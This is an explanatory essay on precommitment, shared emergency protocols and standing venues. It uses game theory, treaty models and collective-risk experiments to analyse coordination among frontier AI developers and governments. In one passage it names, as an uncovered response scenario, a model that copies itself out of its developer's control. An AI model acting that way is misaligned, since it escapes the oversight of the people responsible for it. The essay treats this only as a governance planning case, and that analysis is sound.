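# Precommitment and shared protocols for high-risk technologies, and their use in governing frontier AI

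## Precommitment, shared protocols and standing venues, and the gap they would fill in frontier AI

Precommitment, shared protocols and standing venues are ways for organisations that handle hazardous technologies to prepare to act together in an emergency. Nuclear regulators, health ministries and grid operators have relied on them for decades. Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced AI models have adopted parts of this approach, mostly individually. Several researchers now propose extending it to coordination between companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

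A precommitment is a step an organisation takes now that either guarantees a later action or leaves the organisation worse off if it does not follow through. A shared protocol is a procedure that several organisations have agreed to follow, with common definitions, roles and deadlines. A standing venue is a permanent body or channel through which organisations exchange information and coordinate before and during a crisis.

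### An invented emergency

Suppose a chemical plant stands upstream of two towns, Upton and Lowford, which both draw their drinking water from the river. One night a tank at the plant leaks solvent. The solvent will reach Upton's intake in two hours and take six hours to pass. It will reach Lowford's intake just as it clears Upton's, and take six hours to pass there too. Each town stores enough water for four hours. A pipe joins the two waterworks, so Lowford can supply Upton for the two hours its stored water won't cover, and Upton can later do the same for Lowford.

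Precommitment settles in advance what the towns will do. Closing an intake is expensive and alarming, and a single reading may be wrong, so a manager deciding in the middle of the night has good reason to wait for another sample. The towns therefore agreed years earlier that if the river monitor shows solvent above a stated concentration, the threatened town closes its intake and the other opens the pipe. A reading above that level is a trigger, an observable event or measurement that sets off an action agreed beforehand. The whole rule is an if-then commitment, a precommitment of the form "if this trigger occurs, we will do that". Writing the rule down doesn't bind the towns to follow it, but a valve that closes automatically ensures that the intake is shut, and a heavy fine penalizes a town that refuses to share its water.

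The shared protocol sets out how the towns will do it and who does which part. The works grades leaks by the volume lost and the towns grade them by the concentration at the intake, so "major leak" means different things to them until they agree on one scale. The works' shift leader has a notification duty, which is an obligation to tell named parties of an event within a set time. In this case, the shift leader must tell both towns within thirty minutes. The protocol assigns the job of opening the pipe to Lowford's duty engineer.

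The standing venue is a river control room that the two towns and the works jointly staff all year. Readings from every monitor arrive there, so the three parties work from one estimate of where the solvent is. Between emergencies the same people run drills and correct the telephone list. The precommitment, the protocol and the venue depend on one another. If nobody has settled who opens the pipe, Upton runs out of water after four hours even if the intake closes on time. Even a good procedure fails if Lowford's manager looks at his own reservoir and decides to keep the water.

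*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) takes existing regimes as models for precommitment, shared protocols and standing venues. The International Health Regulations oblige states to report certain health threats by a deadline. The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a common scale for nuclear events, so that officials in different countries need not argue over terms during a crisis. In the United States, designated federal agencies convene the owners and operators of each critical industry through permanent channels.

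### Common knowledge

Lowford's manager has to pump first and trust Upton to pump later. Whether he does depends on his beliefs about Upton, and Upton's plans depend on its manager's beliefs about him. Philosophers and game theorists distinguish mutual knowledge from common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it, and common knowledge if every member also knows that every member knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only one who knows. Once one student mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

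An announcement of this sort can change behaviour even when it tells nobody anything new. In a puzzle from the same entry, two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so everyone already knows that at least one diner is messy. The cook announces this and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring, because the messy face each sees might be the only one. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have known that she herself was messy and wiped her face at the first ring. Both wipe their faces at the second ring, using reasoning that could not have started without the announcement.

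Private messages over an unreliable line do not have the same effect. Lowford's manager cannot be sure that his message reached Upton until Upton confirms it, Upton cannot be sure that the confirmation arrived until he confirms that, and no number of confirmations creates common knowledge. In practice, organisations come close enough by using a channel that they can all see the others watching, and by fixing in advance who must report what, and when. Mengesha credits the deadlines in the International Health Regulations with creating common knowledge in this way. But common knowledge that an alarm has sounded does not create common knowledge of how everyone will respond, and much of his argument about AI depends on this distinction.

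### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies began to publish safety frameworks, policies stating which model capabilities call for which safeguards, in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and METR counted twelve published policies. Many of the provisions are if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example: if a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Holden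 Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He calls the capability in the "if" a tripwire, and in his worked example a developer that cannot yet provide the safeguards should neither deploy the model nor even store it. In the ideal test of his tripwire, novices would try to build a real weapon with the model's help and be compared with a control group. Nobody can run that test, so developers use easier substitutes such as sets of biology questions, and Karnofsky suggests acting when results show that a model is near the tripwire, before there is proof that it has crossed it.

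### Mengesha's argument

A safety framework resembles Upton's rule for closing its own intake, without the pipe to Lowford. Mengesha grants that the frameworks have clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and provisions for withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards. But he complains that nearly all the effort goes into prevention, by one company and against one type of hazard at a time. He finds no explicit trigger or response for cases that extend beyond a single company or type of hazard, such as a cyberattack that compromises biosafety in a research laboratory, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further.

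Prevention will sometimes fail. Mengesha, citing the sociologist Charles Perrow, argues that even safeguards that are about 99 per cent reliable are unlikely to guarantee containment in a complex system. If a hundred independent dangerous situations arise, and safeguards have a 99 per cent chance of holding in each, the chance that they hold every time is about 37 per cent. Mengesha expects additional effort to achieve more in response capacity than in prevention, because so few have invested in response, but he does not conclude that developers should do less to prevent harm.

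Responding to an incident also requires several actors. The developer controls the model, a cloud company may control the computers it runs on, infrastructure operators control the systems at risk, and governments hold the legal powers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise states that no single country or actor can easily cover the full chain from identifying a risk to responding to an incident.

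A developer can lose money by preparing for emergencies even when society benefits. Suppose that a standby team and a set of tested contacts would cost one developer $10 million a year and spare society $100 million in expected losses, $4 million of which would have fallen on the developer. Society would gain ten times the outlay, but the developer would be $6 million worse off. Economists call this kind of preparation a public good. Its benefits are spread widely while its costs fall on whoever provides it, so each party would rather someone else did. Mengesha adds that vagueness helps a company bargain with regulators and rivals, and that a precise trigger carries risks, since false alarms damage credibility and missed alarms let harm grow. He concludes that the coordination gap, the lack of agreed ways for developers, governments and infrastructure operators to respond together when prevention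 fails, is structural, meaning that it can persist even if nobody is careless.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives part of this reasoning to explain why the company no longer promises to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That passage is about prevention, but if competition makes a company less willing to commit to safeguards on its own products, it should make the company even less willing to pay for preparations that mostly benefit others.

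The argument establishes that there is pressure toward a shortfall in preparation, but not how large the shortfall is. Mengesha surveys policies and proposals but does not measure how well any company or ministry would respond. Companies also have some private reason to prepare, because only a handful train frontier models and a disaster at one could bring public anger and strict regulation on all of them.

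### Publishing a trigger and publishing the reasoning

Mengesha's remedy starts by distinguishing a trigger from what he calls decision logic, the process that converts a signal into action. Lowford may know the exact reading at which Upton closes its intake, but it cannot plan without also knowing whether Upton will draw on the pipe at once or empty its own store first, and whether the mayor can overrule the engineer. Developers have published many triggers but much less about what trade-offs they would make after a trigger fires, and in what order.

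Two episodes from 2026 support his argument. In April, OpenAI classed its model GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability under its own framework, which triggered new deployment safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare this with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from the same month. GPT-5.5 had completed a demanding hacking test in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, yet Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyber capability, so it did not call for any action the company may have taken on the model. Knowing how one company signals danger would not have helped an infrastructure operator interpret the other's signals.

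The second episode concerns a trigger that a company did publish. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress, which covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on 10 November that it had judged the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic said that, in its view, its newest model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible. But no outsider could have used the policy to work out when the threshold was met, because that depended on Anthropic's judgement, and its reasoning was private.

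Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans, through which developers, infrastructure operators and governments would show one another their if-then reasoning in advance. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) makes a related proposal, that working groups settle who is responsible for the response before an incident occurs. Mengesha thinks transparency may be enough to improve coordination substantially, even without legal commitment. This is the weakest part of his argument, since companies that profit from vagueness can file vague plans. He concedes that some would file plans they had neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and that others might mistake a filed plan for real preparation, but he argues that an imperfect mechanism now is better than a perfect one later. That holds only if the early version leads to something stronger instead of becoming a reason to stop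 there.

Governments also have a gap in their preparedness for AI crises. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that developers' thresholds trigger only developers' measures. A notification duty, meanwhile, assumes that the recipient can act on the notice. In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 listed government capabilities against a range of invented AI crises. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. When they counted only measures that could change the course of a crisis by themselves, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32 per cent. The team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings for each item, so the figures are only illustrative. They suggest that coordination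 could help in most emergencies but still be too little in many of them unless somebody also has the power to shut a system down.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Game theory can show when a commitment should change what others do, and which promises their makers would have no reason to keep. But it takes the parties' gains and losses as given, and those of AI developers are largely guesswork. Laboratory experiments put real people in the same situations. Researchers can randomly assign groups to play with or without promises, or with a known or unknown danger point, so they can tell what caused a difference in results. However, the players usually risk small sums for an hour or two and, unlike companies, don't answer to shareholders.

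Case histories of reactors, epidemics and power grids show how real institutions acted when the stakes were real. But there are few of them, they can't show what would have happened without the regime, and an emergency averted by good preparation leaves little evidence. Exercises are an inexpensive way to discover problems such as nobody knowing whom to call, but their findings depend on who picks the scenario. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. Good performance in an exercise is also weak evidence of how participants would perform in a crisis, because they risk nothing by acting in the exercise.

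Audits can compare what developers promised with what they did, provided the promise was specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy in which the company committed to keeping a list of worrying capabilities but left the thresholds and safeguards for them to a later version. An auditor could check that the list existed, but not whether the company had crossed thresholds it had not yet set. Real incidents show how organisations behave when delay has serious consequences and the facts are unclear, but the company involved often controls the record. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) treats the published accounts of that year's AI incidents as partial evidence, biased in a direction that outsiders cannot determine.

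## Theory: when binding oneself in advance changes what others do

A promise to act in an emergency changes other people's plans only if they expect the promiser to keep it. Everyone can see in advance that keeping it may turn out to be burdensome. Since the 1950s, economists have studied what makes such a promise believable anyway, and most of their answers require the promiser to give something up.

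### Giving up options

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that, paradoxically, a negotiator can gain power over an opponent by limiting his own choices. In Schelling's example, a seller knows that a buyer values a house at $20,000, so she has no reason to believe him when he says he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house. Making some of his own options worse helps the buyer only because the seller can see the bet.

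The buyer in this story gains what the seller loses. Emergency arrangements rely more on what Schelling calls a promise, a commitment to the other party that makes both better off. People need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. Textbooks, for example, list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is a privilege because few people would lend to a company they could not sue.

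Commitments to punish are harder to believe. Once an offence has happened, punishing it often hurts both sides, so both would welcome an excuse not to. Someone who spots a loophole before offending can count on the other side to use it. Schelling therefore recommends tying penalties to visible acts and leaving little room for judgement, even if the line is somewhat arbitrary. A rule might penalise carrying a weapon because carrying is easier to observe than intent. AI developers make a similar compromise when they use sets of biology questions as triggers.

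### Plans that stop being best

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed how a government or company can break a promise it sincerely made, even if it has learned nothing new and its goals haven't changed. The plan that is best today may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. Suppose that living there is worth 10 to the households, that a flood would do damage of 50, and that a levee costs taxpayers 30. If the households believed the government would never build a levee, they would stay away. But once the houses are built, it makes sense for the government to spend 30 to prevent damage of 50. The households foresee this and build, so society pays 30 for a benefit of 10.

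Kydland and Prescott put the general case in a model with two periods. People make an early decision, x₁, and a later one, x₂. The early decision depends partly on the policy they expect later, π₂. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given and chooses the π₂ that maximises social welfare, S, from there. In doing so it ignores this term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

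The policy people expect can affect their early decisions, and changes in those decisions can make society better or worse off. Deciding policy at the last moment gives the best result only if one of these effects is zero, either because people don't look ahead or because their early decisions don't matter to society.

A frontier AI developer that has promised to withhold a dangerous model faces the same difficulty. By the time the model crosses the threshold, the company has paid for the training and its customers are waiting. Release may then look like the best choice, and rivals who expect the company to release the model have less reason to hold back. Governments face a problem like the one on the flood plain. If hospitals and banks come to depend on a model, switching it off becomes very disruptive, and organisations that expect the government to leave it on have less reason to keep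 a backup.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. For instance, they suggest that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, with faster changes allowed in emergencies. That exception is awkward for a regime that exists to handle emergencies, because whoever can declare an emergency can also suspend the rule. Such a regime has to settle beforehand who may declare one and on what evidence.

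### Two developers deciding whether to race

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, must each choose whether to hold back a new model until its safeguards work or race to release it. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and its rival gets 3.

These payoffs make an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to. Let p be the probability Alder assigns to Birch holding back. On average, holding back is worth 4p to Alder, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better only if p is more than 2/3. If each company is 60 per cent confident that the other will hold back, both will race, although neither wants to race while the other holds back.

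Reassurance is enough to solve this problem. If Alder visibly and irreversibly holds back first, Birch gets 4 by holding back and 3 by not doing so, so it will hold back too. Publishing response plans could also help if each company believed the other's plan.

If the lone racer's payoff rises to 5, perhaps because the first company to market would win most of the customers, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever the value of p. The companies are now in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all cooperated. If Alder holds back first, Birch races and Alder gets nothing. Mengesha's hope that transparency may be enough without legal commitment is much more plausible in the assurance game than here.

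A bond can turn the dilemma back into an assurance game. Suppose each company deposits 1.5 and forfeits it only if it races while the other holds back. Racing alone now yields 3.5, less than the 4 each company gets when both hold back.

| | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Dilemma with bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each |
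| One races alone | Racer 3, other 0 | Racer 5, other 0 | Racer 3.5, other 0 |
| Confidence needed to hold back | Over 2/3 | None is enough | Over 0.8 |

Racing is now worth 3.5p + 2(1 − p), so Alder will cooperate only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that Birch will too. The bond makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Both companies must post one, because if only Alder did, Birch would still gain by racing, and Alder, knowing this, would race too. Mengesha's proposed registry of response plans includes bonds or insurance that a company would forfeit if it failed to act on its declared trigger.

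The bond also depends on breaches being detected. If a monitor has probability d of catching a company that races alone, that company's expected payoff is 5 − 1.5d, which is less than 4 only if d is more than 2/3. Even with 80 per cent detection, each company would need to be about 91 per cent confident that the other will hold back before doing so itself.

This bond has an escape clause, which lets a party relax its commitment in stated circumstances. Here, a company keeps its deposit if its rival also races. The clause makes signing less risky, but it leaves both companies free to race if each expects the other to. A bond of 2.5 that a company lost whenever it raced would make holding back the better choice whatever its rival did, at least if detection were certain. But a company might hesitate to sign it because it could be stuck with a payoff of 0 if its rival cheated undetected.

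Schelling points out that one binding promise can be enough if the parties move in turn. Suppose Birch commits itself to hold back if Alder does and to race if Alder races. Alder, moving first, gets 4 if it holds back and 2 if it races, so it holds back. Birch's promise is an if-then commitment, with Alder's behaviour as the trigger. But if the parties must move at the same time, both have to bind themselves. Companies that train models in secret are close to that position, since none can see the others' moves before making its own.

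Repetition can sometimes replace the bond. Schelling imagines two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Neither wants to pay first, but if they alternate small payments, neither ever risks more than one. If Alder and Birch played the dilemma repeatedly, and one breach ended cooperation permanently, a company that cheated would gain 1 once and lose 2 in every later round. Neither company would gain by cheating if each valued the next round at least a third as much as the present one. Repetition does not help if the first race permanently settles who wins.

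### Treaties without an enforcer

Companies can ask a court to enforce a bond, but no world government can enforce a treaty between sovereign states, so the treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to stay in and comply. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found in two different models that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises his prediction that either many countries will promise very little or a few will promise a lot.

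*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) gives a classroom example of a pollution treaty. With the simplest numbers, each unit of pollution that a country cuts beyond what it would have cut anyway gives every other country a benefit of 1. Cutting x extra units costs the country x²/2. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so each member cuts one extra unit for every other member.

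In a treaty of three, each member cuts 2 units at a cost of 2 and gains 4 from the others' cuts, for a net gain of 2. If one leaves, the remaining two cut only 1 unit each, so the leaver gains 2 at no cost, the same as if it had stayed. In a treaty of four, each member cuts 3 units at a cost of 4.5 and gains 9, for a net gain of 4.5. A member does better by leaving, because the other three would still cut 2 units each and it would gain 6 at no cost. The same is true of any larger treaty, so none with more than three members survives.

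Less ambitious terms make leaving less tempting. If members give each other's interests half the weight they give their own, the limit rises to five members, and at a tenth, to 21. Harstad uses this reasoning to explain why only 37 countries accepted binding emission cuts under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, while 195 signed the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each sets its own pledge. He finds the broad, shallow design better when there are many potential members and few of them would join regardless of the terms.

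The limit of three comes from the costs and benefits in the example. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) concludes that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but that this number depends on the problem and could be below three or as high as 200. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which favours a narrow agreement with demanding terms. However, a country outside a climate treaty only gets cleaner air, whereas an AI company outside a safety agreement can also take its rivals' customers. If companies just behind the frontier can catch up while the members hold back, the agreement has to include them too.

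States can also change the payoffs. According to *Earth stewardship*, the threat of trade restrictions against countries outside the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, helped bring about cooperation. Like the bond, such a threat makes staying out less profitable. But Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which countries still have to expect one another to take part.

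### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which no team can make a binding promise. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

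If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and the greatest enmity the model allows, e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If enmity between two teams is only 0.5, both choose full safety. The danger also falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

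Knowledge of capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ = 1 and an enmity (e) of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows any capabilities, and 67 per cent if each knows only its own or both know both. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. But more information can also reduce the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both know both. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats many others.

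These results complicate the case for transparency but do not refute it. Disclosing test results can show a rival how close the race is, but a developer can disclose its plans for responding to an emergency without revealing that. Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include such plans or any way for teams to commit to them.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises and penalties to a model in which pairs of developers race for a large prize. Safety precautions reduce a developer's payoff at every step. A developer that skips them avoids that loss and moves faster, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers copy those who do better, so successful strategies spread.

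If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, individual and collective interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. In that range, developers would do best if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Above it, safe behaviour spreads by itself, and below it, developers collectively gain more from speed. Penalising all unsafe development can therefore suppress risks that are worth taking by the model's measure.

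Han and colleagues instead let each pair of developers agree to be safe, and penalise only a developer that breaks the agreement. In the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful strategy is to commit, punish a partner that cheats, and race against anyone that refuses to commit, so refusing brings no advantage. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes the cheaters. But if punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheater, some developers commit and cheat anyway.

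The case for leaving honest risk-takers alone rests on a measure of welfare that excludes harm to the public, because a disaster in the model destroys only the risk-taker's own gains. If a failed AI system could help start an epidemic, speed would be worth the risk to society in far fewer cases. The finding that promises work better with effective penalties does not depend on this exclusion in the same way, because it concerns what developers do to one another.

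### The case against precommitment

A party that binds itself cannot respond freely when circumstances change. In Harstad's treaty model, the best commitment is shorter when the future is less predictable. But short commitments discourage investment in clean technology, because countries expect that if they can cut emissions cheaply, others will demand more of them at the next negotiation. An AI developer might likewise put off building strong safeguards if it expected them to become the minimum required of it. Harstad suggests reopening agreements often but keeping the old terms in force until the parties agree on new ones, so that no party can escape its obligations by stalling.

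Triggers can also be set at the wrong level. Suppose the monitor watching Alder and Birch has a probability f of wrongly accusing a company that has held back, which then loses its deposit. Holding back together is then worth 4 − 1.5f to each company, and racing alone is worth 5 − 1.5d, where d is the probability that the monitor catches a cheat. The bond works only if d − f is more than 2/3, so if one honest company in ten loses its deposit, the monitor must catch at least 77 per cent of cheats. With a more sensitive trigger, the monitor catches more cheats but also accuses more honest companies. Only better measurement is sure to improve both rates.

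Another weakness of a single threshold is that a party can go right up to it without penalty. When harm builds up gradually, Schelling prefers a series of small penalties. To stop a man from kicking a dog, he would threaten a modest punishment for each step the man takes towards the dog. Threats of small penalties are also easier to believe, because the party making them suffers less by carrying them out.

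Renegotiation can also undo a commitment. The seller in Schelling's story could find the third party to the $5,000 bet and offer him a small sum to cancel it. The third party would get nothing if the sale went ahead at $16,000, so he would gain by accepting. A government holding a bond from its leading AI company might similarly prefer to return it rather than see the company fall behind a foreign rival. Spreading the bet among many people makes such a deal harder to arrange, and Schelling also imagines institutions whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

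The most serious objection is that the power to commit can start a race. Schelling imagines a society in which anyone who says "cross my heart" is absolutely bound. The first person to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only accept it or get nothing. If they bargain by letter, both may sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives, which leaves them in stalemate. A person who cannot receive the other's letter can have an advantage, because it cannot deter them. Fear of stalemate may discourage both from committing, but neither can be sure that the other has refrained.

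The same could happen to Alder and Birch if racing together were so dangerous that it was worth −2 to each, with the other payoffs as in the prisoner's dilemma. A company facing a rival that was certain to race would hold back, since 0 is better than −2. Each would therefore gain by being the first to commit irreversibly to racing, for example by signing contracts it could not afford to break. If each signed before learning that the other had, both would get −2. The bond of 1.5 would remove the temptation, because a lone racer would get only 3.5, less than the 4 each company gets when both hold back. The companies could also agree that their promises to hold back take effect only once both have signed, so that neither is bound while waiting for the other.

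## Laboratory experiments on promises, thresholds and joint action

Alder and Birch calculate perfectly and care only about their own payoffs. Real people often do neither, so the theory needs testing on them. Researchers designed many of the experiments with climate change in mind, but the games apply to any group that must share the cost of averting a disaster.

### Messages between two players

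Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, let pairs of players send nonbinding messages before they moved. One of their games resembled the assurance game because both players did best if each gave up a safer option. Pairs reached the best outcome when both players sent messages, but a message from only one player was not enough to ensure it. This is probably because a lone sender gets no reply and so cannot tell whether the other player believes the message.

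A second game included a cooperative option that each player had a reason to abandon. A message from one player still improved coordination, but messages from both did not always do so.

The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that such messages would work even in an assurance game. Alder wants Birch to hold back even if Alder plans to race, because Alder gets 3 from racing alone and only 2 if both race. Alder would therefore promise to hold back whether or not it meant to, so Birch should learn nothing from the promise. *A Test of Aumann's Conjecture* checked this with written messages from one player to the other. When players sent the message before choosing their move, most pairs still reached the best outcome.

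### Groups with a target to reach

In a larger group, one person's sacrifice may achieve nothing unless enough others join in. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without discussion. If the account reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise they risked losing it all.

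A player who paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20. When the risk of loss was 90 per cent, players in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €4 each, yet only half the groups reached the target. Groups generally failed at a risk of 50 per cent, where the two expected payoffs were equal, and at 10 per cent, where paying nothing had the higher expected payoff.

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added promises and inequality. They divided 240 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of six and set the risk of loss at 50 per cent. For the first three rounds, a computer took €2 a round from every player in half the groups. In the other half, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, leaving them with €28 and €40 respectively. In half the groups of each kind,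 players twice announced how much they intended to pay, knowing that the announcements were not binding.

Without announcements, 5 of 10 equal groups and 2 of 10 unequal groups reached the target. With announcements, 7 equal groups and 6 unequal groups did. Players largely kept their promises. For the last three rounds, equal groups promised an average of €29.60 and paid €30. The sample is small, with ten groups of each kind per condition, though Tavoni and colleagues call the improvement dramatic. If announcements had no effect, an increase at least as large as the one in the unequal groups would happen by chance about 8.5 per cent of the time.

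Unequal groups tended to succeed when the richer players paid more early on. If everyone had paid €2 in each remaining round, a poorer player would have finished with €14, the same amount she could expect on average from paying nothing and taking the risk. In the first round where they chose their own payments, richer players paid an average of €3.17 in successful groups and €2.06 in failing ones. Leading AI developers may likewise have to bear more of the burden of an agreement before weaker rivals will join it.

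*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, another experiment of this type, found that communication helped cooperative players to persevere when their group had fallen behind but did not sway committed free riders.

### A threshold that nobody can locate

In Milinski's and Tavoni's experiments, players knew exactly how much their group had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know the exact amount. They assigned 400 students, also at Magdeburg, to 40 groups of ten. Each player had €11 to buy chips for the group, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each of the ten players €0.05, whoever bought it. But unless the group bought enough chips, every player lost €15. Players also had a separate €20, so nobody could go home in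 debt. Before buying chips, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual amount. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges before buying, but they weren't binding.

When the players know that the threshold is 150 chips, each player's fair share is 15. Contributing that share costs a player €6 and leaves her with €12.50 if the others do the same. If she then holds back one chip, she saves €1 but makes everyone, herself included, lose €15, so she has no reason to cheat.

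If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip earns her another €0.05, so she spends €1 to gain €0.20. The ten players together gain €2, so the group would do best to buy all 200 chips. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore changes the game from something like an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

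The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. When the threshold and the loss were both known, 8 of 10 groups averted the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one player gave far less than he or she had pledged. When only the loss was uncertain, and could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 groups averted it, since even the smallest possible loss was worth averting. When only the threshold was uncertain, no group bought enough chips to be safe, and only one had any chance of averting the loss (7 per cent). When both were uncertain, three groups had a chance, of at most 20 per cent. None of these four groups averted the loss.

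On average, players who didn't know the threshold pledged slightly more chips than those who did (15.8 against 14.7) but bought about half as many (7.7 against 15.1). Many said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals to encourage others to give. The pledges were therefore a misleading guide to which groups would succeed.

### How much uncertainty is too much

A chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrow enough. Let X be the loss, R the width of the range, c the price of a chip and b what each chip earns its buyer directly. If the others do their share, buying is worthwhile when X/R + b is at least c, so R can be at most X/(c − b). With X = 15, c = 1 and b = 0.05, the limit is about 15.8 chips.

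*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction by adding three narrower ranges, with 100 new students playing each. The first and last rows of the table come from the 2012 experiment.

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Groups certain to avert the loss | Average chips per group | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
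|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

The sharpest change occurred where the theory predicted, between the ranges of 145 to 155 and 140 to 160. In the narrower range, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of doing so. No group had any chance in the wider one. The theory predicts less accurately how much people give beyond the limit. Purely selfish players would buy nothing, but groups facing the widest range bought an average of 77 chips.

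Better knowledge can therefore increase effort without preventing the disaster. When the range shrank from 100 chips to 30, groups bought nearly 50% more chips, but every group still crossed the threshold. The extra effort would be valuable if harm grew gradually, but it does little against a disaster that happens all at once.

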